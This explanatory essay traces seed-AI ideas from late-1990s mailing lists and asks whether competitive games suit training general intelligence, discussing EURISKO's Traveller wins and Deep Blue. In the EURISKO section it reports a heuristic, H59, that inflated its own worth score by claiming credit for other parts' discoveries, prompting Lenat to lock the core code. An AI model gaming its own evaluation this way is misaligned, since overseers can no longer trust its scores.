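# Teaching a Seed AI to Play Competitive Games: Is Game Play a Useful Training Domain for General Intelligence?

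## What is a seed AI, and why did it matter what it practised on?

A seed AI is a program that can understand and rewrite its own code, and that uses this ability to become far more intelligent than it was at the start. The idea took shape in the late 1990s among futurists and programmers who mostly met on mailing lists. Their goal was general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains, including new ones. Nobody had a seed AI, and anyone who hoped to build one had to decide what it should practise on while it was still weak. Competitive games, in which players try to beat one another under fixed rules, were one candidate.

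The idea of a seed AI is older than the term. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested writing a simple program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought might take about as much work as educating a human child. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, counts both men as forerunners. Turing's proposal already raised the problem of what to teach such a machine.

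### A program that rewrites itself

The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was eighteen when he used it on a mailing list in September 1998. His *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998) announced a long, half-finished design document with a section on seed AIs. He credited Max More, a philosopher on the list, with provoking it by doubting that human-level AI would lead to anything beyond that level. A year later another reader, Rob Harris, said he had taken the term for a flashy word for artificial life. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: seed AI* (1999), let stand his claim to have invented the term and his one-line definition, "an AI that understands its own source code" and can rewrite it. Harris also asked how anyone would make a program "understand" anything, and Yudkowsky sent him a link to the design document.

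*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines a seed AI more fully as an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Recursive improvement means that each better version is also better at making the next one.

*Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, describes a program that rewrites itself without human help. Ordinary software depends on people to improve it. LessWrong contributors have contrasted seed AI with Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, and Cyc, a huge store of common-sense facts, both of which need people to edit their code.

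Programs that learn are a harder case, because in a sense they do change themselves. In February 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguished three kinds of self-modification. In the first, a human brain acquires new knowledge and even new ways of learning, but its basic machinery stays the same. The other two are hypothetical: a brain that adds new neurotransmitters to itself, and one that rebuilds itself molecule by molecule. In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that the human case is "weak" self-improvement, or learning, while the two hypothetical cases are "strong". In weak self-improvement, a fixed improver works on a growing store of material. His example is human culture, in which knowledge has accumulated faster and faster while brains have stayed essentially the same. In a seed AI, the gains would also improve the improver itself.

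That feedback doesn't guarantee continued improvement. Yampolskiy guesses that a program for speeding up other programs, run on its own code, would gain perhaps 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. He also reports an objection that the plan is circular, because starting the process would already require greater than human ability.

Yudkowsky expected a slow start. In the earliest stage he described, the program would help its programmers about as much as an ordinary optimising compiler, a tool that makes code run faster without changing its design. Later it would improve a handful of its own parts. It would then take over a significant share of the work, with the programmers still supplying nearly all the ideas. After that it would make the same kinds of improvement as they did, but less well. So a seed AI would depend on people for most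 of its early development, and they would choose what it worked on.

### Who was talking, and where

The other lists grew out of the Extropians list, a mailing list for people who expected technology to transform human life. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, described its usual topics as spectacular technology, futuristic science, anarcho-capitalist ethics and heated debates about policy in the remote future. In September 1998 its members spent about two weeks discussing the "singularity", the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones. Participants included Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and Vernor Vinge, the novelist who had popularised the word. A selection of the posts survives as Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*.

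Some readers complained that the list offered too little on what to do now and had too many poor posts. Yudkowsky responded in 1999 with a restricted list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the singularity. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", followed in February 2000. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, for people who would rather not go over the basics again.

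In July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence"; it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) had set 2010 as the target date and thought 2005 would be better.

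A more academic group overlapped with this one. Around 2002, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title *Real AI*, but Goertzel thought the title too controversial. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he recalls emailing friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in 1997, but Goertzel learned this only some years later. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) distinguish this work from "narrow AI", programs for one specific task such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* for the volume, which also has chapters by Peter Voss, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter. Wang (2007) records in the online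 guide *Artificial General Intelligence* that about forty researchers came to a first workshop in 2006 and that regular conferences began in 2008.

The early texts are evidence of little more than what people argued at the time. Yudkowsky later called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

### Why a self-improving program needs tasks

When a program proposes a change to its own code, the program or its programmers must decide whether to keep the change. They cannot decide from the code alone, so they need to compare how the old and new versions perform on some task. For example, if the old version wins 60 out of 100 games of tic-tac-toe against a fixed opponent and the new version wins 75, that is a reason to keep the new version.

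With one task the comparison is fairly simple. Yampolskiy lists the usual measures: the new version may solve the same problems faster, use less memory or make fewer errors. General software is more awkward, because a change that helps in one area may do harm in another. Perhaps the version that wins 75 games has become worse at arithmetic. One way to settle the matter is to give each task *i* a weight *wᵢ*, measure the program's score *sᵢ* on it, and keep a change only if the weighted total

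Σ *wᵢsᵢ*

goes up. But somebody has to pick the tasks and the weights, and that choice decides what "better" means. Yampolskiy's suggestion is to approximate general intelligence with IQ tests adapted for machines, which moves the choice to whoever writes the test.

Some designs, including Schmidhuber's, would have a program rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is an improvement. Even such a proof needs a prior statement of what counts as an improvement.

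The need is greatest at the start, because a weak program can understand only small pieces of a complicated system, and it is itself a complicated system. Yudkowsky therefore expected a young seed AI to work on small parts of itself, using simple, clear-cut measures of performance that its programmers would supply. In *The Plan to Singularity* he had asked the practical question, "What is the AI doing?" His best existing example was Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which had shown promise at both game-playing and circuit design, though Yudkowsky regarded source code as an AI's natural domain.

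### Games around 2000, and how a program learns from them

AI researchers had long worked on games, and around 2000 their programs were much stronger at chess than at Go. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, although *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that it could not apply that skill to any other problem without heavy reprogramming. A good amateur could still beat the best Go programs. Go offers far more moves per turn than chess, and it is hard to tell who is ahead in a half-finished game, so the fast calculation that worked in chess achieved little in Go. Machines have since passed the best humans at both games. In Go the turning point came in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

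Deep Blue's strength came mostly from its designers and its hardware. The proposals for a seed AI depend on a program that learns, and tic-tac-toe is enough to show how such a program can work.

**Reinforcement learning** is learning by trial and error from a score, or reward. Let the program receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It keeps a table with an estimated value *V* for every position, starting at 0, and usually picks the move that leads to the most valuable position, with an occasional random move so that it keeps trying new things. After each of its moves it adjusts the value of the position *s* it has just left towards the value of the position *s′* it has reached:

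*V(s)* ← *V(s)* + *α*[*V(s′)* − *V(s)*]

Here *α* is a small number, say 0.1, that sets how fast the program learns. Suppose the program makes a winning move by chance. The finished game is worth 1, so the value of the position just before the win rises from 0 to 0.1. If the same game happens again, that value rises to 0.19, and the value of the position one step earlier rises from 0 to 0.01. Over many games, credit for the win spreads back to the opening moves, without anyone telling the program which moves were good.

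The table changes here, but the update rule stays as the programmer wrote it, so in Yudkowsky's terms this is weak self-improvement. A seed AI would also try to replace the rule with a better one, and might use its results at tic-tac-toe to judge the replacement.

Tic-tac-toe is a **zero-sum game**: one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. With the scores above, a win and a loss add up to 0, and so do two draws. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs are not in a zero-sum game, because they succeed or fail together. Zero-sum games are easier to reason about because a player can assume that the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and choose the move whose worst outcome is least bad. If both players do this perfectly, tic-tac-toe ends in a draw.

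The program also needs an opponent. In **self-play**, it plays against itself or an earlier version of itself. The tic-tac-toe program can play both X and O, learn from both sides, and get through thousands of games without a human player. Its opponent improves as it does, so the programmers don't have to keep finding stronger players. In a game this small, though, the program soon has nothing left to learn, because two perfect players always draw.

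**Transfer** is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. In Connect Four, for example, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. To measure transfer from tic-tac-toe to Connect Four, a researcher could train one copy of a program on tic-tac-toe, leave another untrained, and then give both the same number of practice games of Connect Four. Any advantage the first copy has over the second is transfer. The value table would give no advantage, because none of its positions occur in Connect Four. A program that had learned the idea of a fork, a move that makes two threats when the opponent can block only one, might do better, because forks win in both games.

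### Measuring intelligence and producing it

People who argue about games and AI often confuse two questions. One is whether games can *measure* general intelligence, which would make them a good testbed (a set of tasks for finding out what a system can do). The other is whether practising games can *produce* general intelligence, which would make them a good training domain (a set of tasks from which a system learns).

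A task can be useful for testing an ability but not for training it, or the other way round. An optician's chart measures eyesight well, but reading it every morning doesn't improve anyone's eyesight. Tic-tac-toe can be useful practice, because a child may learn from it to make two threats at once and then do the same in other games. But it is nearly worthless as a test of intelligence, because it has fewer than six thousand reachable positions, and a program can avoid ever losing by looking up the right move for each one in a list.

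Testing a seed AI is hard to separate from training it, because the scores that measure the program also determine which of its rewrites are kept. If its only task were tic-tac-toe, it could replace all its code with a list of the right moves. The new version would be faster and smaller and would make no mistakes, so it would count as an improvement on every measure the task provides, even though it could no longer improve itself.

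## Why did some researchers want to start with games?

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to play from a list of right moves, but most games are far too large for that. Researchers liked games long before anyone spoke of seed AI, partly because games let them see quickly whether an idea worked. They built champion board-game players, simulated pilots or programs that make discoveries, and few of them wanted a program to rewrite itself. Several of their reasons for using games apply even more strongly to a program that has to judge its own changes.

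### A clear score and cheap practice

The computer scientist Susan Epstein set out the traditional case for games in *Game Playing* (1999). A game has a starting position, legal moves from every position, and final positions with a score for each player under the rules, so playing to win is a well-defined problem. For a seed AI, the rules would therefore define what counts as a better version. If the program practised summarising newspaper articles instead, somebody would have to judge the summaries, and two readers might disagree.

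The score is a thin signal, though. It usually comes only at the end, so a program that loses after forty moves gets one number and no hint about which move was the mistake. It also takes many games to tell a small improvement from luck. Suppose the old version of a program wins 60 per cent of its games against a fixed opponent and the new version wins 61 per cent. If each version plays *n* games, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far luck alone will push it) is

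√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.61 × 0.39) / *n*]

*n* has to be about 19,000 for the difference of 0.01 to be twice that size. A computer can play that many games of tic-tac-toe in seconds. A robot learning to stack cups, at a minute per attempt, would need nearly four weeks of continuous work to compare the two versions. A young seed AI would probably make mostly small improvements, so it would need tasks it could repeat many times quickly.

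Douglas Lenat (1983) concluded in *EURISKO*, from his own work on programs that make discoveries, that such a program must be able to carry out or simulate its experiments. It can do this with a game that runs inside the computer. It could not test anything in exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, even though Lenat liked unexplored subjects and few are less explored.

Games are also free of noise, by which Epstein meant that the program gets the position directly, without an instrument in between. When a robot drops a cup, the cause may be a bad plan, a greasy gripper or a badly adjusted camera, but a chess program that loses its queen can only have chosen a bad move. Her definition also includes games of chance such as backgammon and poker. A backgammon program can't predict the dice, but it always knows exactly what they showed.

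A fixed opponent stops being a useful test once a program wins every game, because a good change and a useless one then get the same perfect score. Self-play is one way around this. TD-Gammon, the best backgammon program of the 1990s, trained a neural network on millions of games between two copies of itself. In 1998 it lost to the world champion, Malcolm Davis, by only eight points over 100 games, and after a later correction its author, Gerald Tesauro, thought it slightly better than the best people. Dice give backgammon about 400 continuations per turn, far too many for a search like Deep Blue's, so most of TD-Gammon's strength came from practice. But Epstein notes that the creators of TD-Gammon and similar programs gave them the right raw material to learn from.

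### Why go on after Deep Blue?

By 1999 programs had beaten the human champions at chess, checkers and Othello, so Epstein had to explain why research on games should continue. One of her reasons was that people were still much better at some games, such as Go. Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then through six amateur dan grades and nine professional grades. The best program played at about 4 kyu, while a person can reach 5 kyu in several months. There was a prize of about $1.8 million for the first program to beat three of Taiwan's best teenage players before 2000, but Go programmers generally expected no one to win it.

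Few other tasks have as fine a scale of human skill as Go, so a researcher could measure a program's progress, and how much further it had to go, without inventing a test.

Her other reason was that people everywhere play games, and probably prefer the ones that suit human strengths. A program that played many games well, she argued, would have to simulate important cognitive skills. This is an early form of the case for general game playing. The argument doesn't hold for a single game, because a person and a program could get the same result by very different means, and the score would not show the difference. According to her own survey, Deep Blue could evaluate 50 to 100 billion moves in three minutes, while chess experts consider only a few moves and rarely look more than eight or nine ahead, counting each player's move separately. In experiments, Go experts' eyes settled on the correct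 move within about 0.3 seconds. People also learn from their mistakes during a match and do not need millions of games to become experts.

Epstein therefore proposed three harder problems. A program should describe a particular opponent's style and weaknesses in ordinary language. It should annotate a game so well that readers could not tell its notes from a human expert's in a newspaper. And it should teach a game until the student plays as well as the teacher. Epstein hoped these tasks would lead to programs that model other agents and explain their reasons. However, only the teaching problem keeps the clear score that drew some researchers to games, because it can be settled by playing. People have to judge the descriptions and annotations.

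### Computer games and their customers

John Laird and Michael van Lent, at the University of Michigan, wanted a different kind of game. *Human-level AI's Killer Application* (2000) begins with their view that hardly anyone was working on human-level AI because hardly any application needed it. For almost every job, a specialised program was cheaper and easier to build, even if it was more rigid. They wanted an application that would need the whole range of human abilities at once: quick reactions, planning, language, common sense and learning.

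The researchers had first tried military training. An exercise for four pilots can require more than twenty aircraft plus air controllers, and putting a person in every seat is very expensive. From 1991 they worked with other groups on simulated pilots, and in 1997 they demonstrated aircraft that flew missions on their own. But the simulators were costly, and researchers had to master a lot of doctrine and tactics before they could start.

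Commercial computer games had many of the same attractions and few of the expenses. For $49.95 a researcher got a detailed world that somebody else had built, sometimes with an interface for AI programs. Researchers didn't need robot cameras or motors, so a small group could concentrate on thinking and leave out computer vision. Expert players were easy to find. Laird and van Lent meant games such as *Quake*, *StarCraft* and *EverQuest*. They explicitly excluded chess, checkers, bridge, Othello and Go because they thought these use only a few human abilities, such as search and decision making.

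Laird and van Lent wanted characters that behave like people, so theirs is not quite an argument for competitive games. They contrasted this goal with that of RoboCup, a robot-soccer contest that aims to build the best players. Their list of roles for AI includes enemies and strategic opponents, but also partners, shopkeepers, sports commentators and directors who adjust a story as it unfolds. They saw games as the place where researchers would put the abilities together, and did not claim that a program would become intelligent by playing.

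These researchers expected the games industry to drive AI research. People spent more on computer games than on films, and some publishers already advertised their AI. Most game characters ran on simple hand-written routines that gave an illusion of intelligence in a few situations, and Laird and van Lent expected developers to move beyond these. This expectation is a weak point in the case for games, because other researchers they cite held that characters need only a façade of intelligence and a strong personality. If players are content with that, studios have the same reason as everyone else to buy the cheap, specialised solution.

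Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher in computational neuroscience, had made a similar commercial argument to the Extropians by January 2002. *Re: rambling question on AI* (Sandberg, 2002) calls game AI "a good intermediate step". Sandberg reasoned that every AI project needs a testbed, and that one that also worked in commercial games would bring in money. Studios would save a lot if they could use one general AI without tuning it for each game. If customers' copies sent experience back, the AI could also learn from a huge number of players at once, or at least collect statistics on them.

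The last idea goes further than Laird and van Lent, because it has players train the system. Revenue from games would help a project survive, but that is no reason to think games teach a program more than other paying work would. Sandberg promised to take his neural networks into gaming once he thought they had general intelligence, which leaves open how they would get it.

### How EURISKO changed its own heuristics

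Seed-AI writers had one striking example, Lenat's EURISKO, of a program that practised on a game and changed itself as it went. It was about twenty years old by the time of Sandberg's post. Yudkowsky called EURISKO perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, according to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong post.

EURISKO grew out of the failure of an earlier program, AM, the "Automated Mathematician", which Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford, finished in 1976. He gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to find examples of a new concept; another was to generalize any concept with few examples. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a magazine-style account based on interviews with Lenat, reports that AM went from sets to whole numbers, then to addition and multiplication. Reversing multiplication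 gave it divisors, and a search for extreme cases turned up the numbers with only two divisors, the primes. After about 200 discoveries, its results got worse. It produced such things as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent.

Lenat concluded that heuristics about sets were a poor guide to numbers. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) gives the same diagnosis, that AM could not discover new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. The obvious remedy was to let the heuristics operate on each other.

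For years the results were terrible. AM had worked by making small changes to short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language in which many mathematical ideas take a line or two. A small change to a short definition often gives another sensible definition. Heuristics were much longer, some more than a page, and a small change to a page of code usually breaks it. Lenat gradually split each heuristic into dozens of labelled "slots", which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. After that, small changes often produced usable heuristics.

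EURISKO stored each heuristic as a set of slots, with slots for its worth (on a scale up to 1,000), its conditions and its actions. It stored every other concept, such as a prime number or a type of gun, in the same way, so one heuristic could examine, copy and alter another.

Lenat describes one such change. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, which triggered another heuristic that recommended trying to generalise anything with a good record. H12 decided when to act using a quick test of whether it might be relevant and a slower test of whether it was. The quick test had several parts joined by AND. EURISKO made a copy of H12, called H12′, that joined them with OR instead.

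Suppose a cook's quick test for making an omelette is "there are eggs AND there is a pan". With OR instead, the cook would start checking the recipe every time there was a pan, even without eggs. Similarly, H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12 but passed the slow test no more often, so the extra checking was wasted.

EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. Another prohibited generalising the quick test at all, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were too sweeping, so the program gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it worked. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

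A failed rewrite had thus changed how the program would make later rewrites. This goes beyond the weak self-improvement of the tic-tac-toe learner but still falls well short of a seed AI. Lenat had stored EURISKO's main control loop in the same editable form, hoping the program would improve that too, but every attempt produced bugs.

Self-editing also let EURISKO's heuristics raise their own scores without being useful. One new heuristic, H59, quickly rose to a worth of 999, and Lenat could not see why. Whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO would otherwise have been able to edit any safeguard Lenat wrote, so he made a small core of the code uneditable. A score is useful for judging rewrites only if the rewrites cannot alter it, and EURISKO could not alter the result of a public tournament.

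### The Traveller tournaments

The tournament was for *Traveller*, a science-fiction game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron version, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of warships, under rules that fill well over a hundred pages. A ship has about 50 features, such as armour, engines, fuel and weapons, and most of them can take around ten values. That allows something like 10⁵⁰ designs for one ship, and a fleet may have up to 100 different ships. The battles need little skill, so the better fleet usually wins.

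Lenat typed in 146 concepts that described the game, some of them only a month before the tournament of July 1981. He also supplied a reasonable starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then altered fleets and set them against each other in simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes. Its learning procedure was more elaborate than keeping the winner:

1. It listed the differences between the winning and the losing fleet.
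2. It wrote several general rules, any one of which would have favoured the winner.
3. It checked these rules against the records of earlier battles.
4. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight.

Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. In that case EURISKO kept all the rules involved but lowered their worth, then tried a very different fleet.

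At first the alterations were random. The program then found that fleets did better with more armour and with more, smaller ships, and it used these patterns to guide further changes. It lowered the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 after finding that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. Other lessons came by accident. In one battle the losing side had only a lifeboat left, and the enemy could not hit it, round after round. EURISKO made such a boat a standard part of the fleet, and later found an otherwise useless ship whose one weapon could destroy an enemy's lifeboat.

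One argument for starting with games is that a computer can repeat them quickly. Johnson estimates that there were about 10,000 simulated battles. Most battles at the tournament took two to four hours, so people would have needed more than two years of continuous play to fight that many.

Almost every other entrant in San Mateo, California, brought about twenty big ships, each with one very large gun. The game's designers had reached the same fleet design with a mathematical model. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire sank about 15 of EURISKO's ships and 5 of the enemy's, leaving EURISKO with 81 ships against 15. After the second exchange it had 70 against 11, and after the fourth, 46 against 1. The fifth exchange ended the battle.

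EURISKO won all six rounds, although Lenat had never played the game before. One opponent did some calculations and resigned before either side fired. The opponent in the final also gave up, after Lenat explained that if he began to lose, he would leave only the unhittable boat in the line, withdraw and repair everything else, and restart the battle as often as necessary.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and, Lenat told Johnson, announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. The changes included a ban on repairs and made many of the old designs illegal or useless. EURISKO won again, with a fleet of mostly fast ships that had no armour. According to Lenat, the organisers then said they would discontinue the tournament if he entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

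### How much was Lenat's work?

Lenat shared credit for the wins with his program, EURISKO. Each morning he read the results of the night's run, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He attributed about 60 per cent of the 1981 win to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO, and thought that neither could have won without the other. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. He recognised the importance of the rest, and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time.

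The percentages are his own impression. To measure the program's share, someone would have to run EURISKO on *Traveller* without him and see how well he did with only a plain battle simulator. The wins came with no such comparison.

Critics had made a related complaint about AM. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as their example of a wider fault in AI research: people build large, impressive programs without stating clearly what theory they embody. They wrote that AM performed impressively, but that its techniques were somewhat obscure and other researchers could not build on it. In an online post, Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, similarly called AM a methodological failure despite its interesting and novel behaviour, because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and where it failed.

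These objections were about AM, and the tournament results partly answer them for EURISKO. Lenat judged whether AM's mathematical concepts were interesting, which is partly a matter of opinion, but he didn't judge whether his fleet won its battles. Still, a win doesn't show what caused it any more than a list of discoveries does, and for decades outsiders could not inspect the program. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* pointed out in 2009 that Lenat had not released the code and that nobody was known to have confirmed his results. The post suggested that EURISKO might be another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people. Yudkowsky replied that he was glad the code was unpublished because he thought such loosely understood self-modification was dangerous.

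In November 2023, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* finding the code for both programs in public archives, after noticing that Lenat's thesis gave AM's location on a university computer. The post's full title also lists *Traveller*, with a question mark. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 has published a version of the program that runs on a modern revival of Lenat's old programming system. The missing comparison may now be possible if the fleet-design files have survived.

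### What EURISKO learned from Traveller

The 1982 win is the best evidence that practice had taught EURISKO more than how to build one good fleet, though it shows transfer only between two versions of the same game. EURISKO's most general finding was that the right choice in fleet design is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it, such as 96 ships when the rules allowed 100. Under the new rules, the same heuristic quickly led to a ship with almost no defence, which filled a key role in the new fleet.

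There is little evidence that EURISKO's heuristics transferred between less similar domains. Lenat added tic-tac-toe and Go to check that his concepts about games were general. EURISKO found Go versions of strategies such as the feint and the trap, but Lenat had supplied those strategies himself with chess and bridge in mind. The program never played Go well. He describes no case in which a heuristic learned from *Traveller* helped it with mathematics or electronics.

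Much of what EURISKO learned was about oddities in the rulebook. Each hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and the ship could fight on as before. Lenat admitted that such loopholes had little to do with real naval design. But he thought the game's lack of realism was an advantage, because human players relied on analogies with real warfare and left much of the space of possible fleets unexplored.

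Lenat tried EURISKO on several other subjects, and the comparison suggests why *Traveller* worked. In elementary mathematics, about 500 hours of running produced 200 interesting concepts but no powerful new heuristics specific to the subject, perhaps because so many mathematicians had already studied it. The two subjects that suited the program best were *Traveller* and the design of three-dimensional microchips. Both were new, had a vast number of possible designs, and allowed quick tests inside the computer. Lenat warned that this explanation was circular, since he had drawn his criteria from the successes they were meant to explain. If he was right, though, competition was not what mattered, because chip design has no opponent. Chess would be a doubtful choice because people have studied it for centuries.

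Quick simulated tests also limit what a program can learn. Lenat observed that a program that learns only from a simulator cannot get beyond the knowledge that went into the simulator. From a simulation of Newton's physics, it might work out Newton's laws, but never Einstein's. The rules of *Traveller* limited EURISKO in the same way, however many battles it simulated.

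## Why did others think that games teach the wrong thing?

Lenat worried that a simulator can teach only what its makers put into it. Others had the more basic objection that a program can play a game at the highest level without learning anything it could use elsewhere, and perhaps without learning at all. They usually cited Deep Blue as an example.

### Winning without being able to do anything else

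In 1958 three founders of AI research, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. They acknowledged that the machine might instead be to the human mind what the wheel is to the leg, extremely effective and perhaps very simple, but nothing like what it replaced. They saw no sign of such a device. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* quotes the passage and points to Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov but couldn't play checkers.

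In September 1999, members of the Extropians list argued about whether Deep Blue's chess play was cognition. Yudkowsky wrote that brute force had crushed Kasparov, and called Deep Blue "an autonomic process that happened to play chess". Robert Bradbury disagreed in *Cognution* (1999), writing that he also picks from a list of options when he chooses a line of code or turns the car right instead of left. He said that if Deep Blue's choices weren't cognition, much of what he did all day wasn't either.

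Bradbury then proposed something close to training a seed AI on chess. Two copies of Deep Blue would play each other, and each would use its assessments of positions to adjust how deeply it searched and which lines it dropped. He thought the result would be very close to AI. Yudkowsky replied that it would not be creative, would have no model of itself, could not represent general content, and would have goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. When someone asked whether he could prove that people have these abilities, Yudkowsky answered that he was talking about Deep Blue, not computers in general, which he thought could have them too.

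Yudkowsky seems right about this particular proposal. The feedback would change a few settings of a chess program, so at best it would produce a chess program with better settings.

The exchange also covered how far brute force could go. If a program considers *b* moves in each position and looks *d* moves ahead, it has to examine about *bᵈ* positions. Matt Gingell put *b* at about 15 for chess, so a computer has to be about 15 times faster to search one move further. A program that examines 200 million positions a second gets through 36 billion in three minutes, enough to search almost nine moves ahead (15⁹ is about 38 billion). Go has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, so the same computer would search only four or five moves ahead unless the program could discard most of them. Gingell thought brute force might never work for Go, and AlphaGo did need more than speed. It used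 neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

Spike Jones drew a more hopeful lesson from chess. He said players had come to accept that their own brains run some kind of algorithm, so they could easily imagine computers driving cars, recognising faces and writing software. He also suggested that enough computing power could do everything people do. Yudkowsky replied that a program that can recognise a good idea but not come up with one needs a great deal of brute force to make up the difference, and that somebody still has to program the recognition. This is easy in chess, because the rules define checkmate, but no such rule defines a good theory of economics.

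In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) agreed with critics that the machine was unintelligent, because it could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected many commentators' objection that it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. A grandmaster might unconsciously compare the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier, and be aware only of the right one coming to mind. A computer doing the same would look as blind as Deep Blue, because we could watch it check all 10,000. McDermott compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

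The serious complaint that remains is narrowness, which is a strong reason not to use a chess title as a test of general intelligence. It is a weaker argument against using games for training, because Deep Blue hardly practised, so its win can't show what a program would gain by learning from games. *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, a 1997 post to a mailing list for humanities scholars, quotes a description of the machine as a turbocharged "expert system" that drew on stored information and did not learn about its opponent as it played.

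### Whose intelligence is it?

Ben Goertzel had a different doubt, which also applies to programs that learn. If a person has to adapt a program to each new game, the general intelligence may be the person's. Suppose a programmer spends six months turning a chess program into a good checkers program, and another six turning that into a backgammon program. The programmer and the program together can handle a wide range of games, but the program alone can play only backgammon.

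Bradbury had made a similar point in defending Deep Blue, saying that the people who wrote it had in some respects served as its cognition. *Raising AI* (Bieger et al., 2014) describes how this works in machine learning generally. People choose the features the learner should attend to, the variables, the ranges they should stay in, and the reward. They then release the system into its environment or a simulation of it, and start again by hand for the next task.

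This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge a seed AI by its game results. If its programmers adjust it between games, its scores may go up because the programmers are learning rather than the AI. Lenat tried to separate these two causes when he roughly split the credit for *Traveller*.

Some chess researchers were already trying to reduce the human contribution to their programs. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) collected the views of five of them. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who worked on Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, reported that strong human players had several times revised its formula for judging positions, with little improvement, and had occasionally made it worse. He suggested that experts should only name the features that matter, such as an isolated pawn (one with no friendly pawn on the columns next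 to it), and that statistics from recorded games should determine how much each feature counts.

Robert Levinson's program, Morph, went further. It looked only one move ahead and had to discover useful patterns from its own games, without any built-in knowledge that having more pieces is good. After three months Levinson reported encouraging signs, though he had designed its way of describing patterns specifically for chess.

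A third panellist, David Wilkins of the research institute SRI, proposed a new kind of tournament that would prevent people from tailoring their programs' evaluation of positions. That is a good answer to Goertzel as far as testing goes, because if the programmer can't intervene, any adaptation is the program's own.

A strict version of the objection would also be too broad, because it would apply to people, who need help with new games too. A child learning chess gets the rules and a lot of advice from somebody else, but the child does the adapting, without anyone having to add a chess module to the child's brain.

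### Why winners tend to be specialists

Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who contributed to Goertzel and Pennachin's book, used Deep Blue to argue that generality reduces performance. A machine with a fixed amount of time for each move can spend all of it on chess or some of it on abilities useful elsewhere. By Gingell's figure, a program that used fourteen-fifteenths of its time on general machinery would search one move less deeply than a specialist on the same computer. Between two otherwise equal programs, the one that searches more deeply will usually win, so selecting programs by their wins will tend to eliminate general ones.

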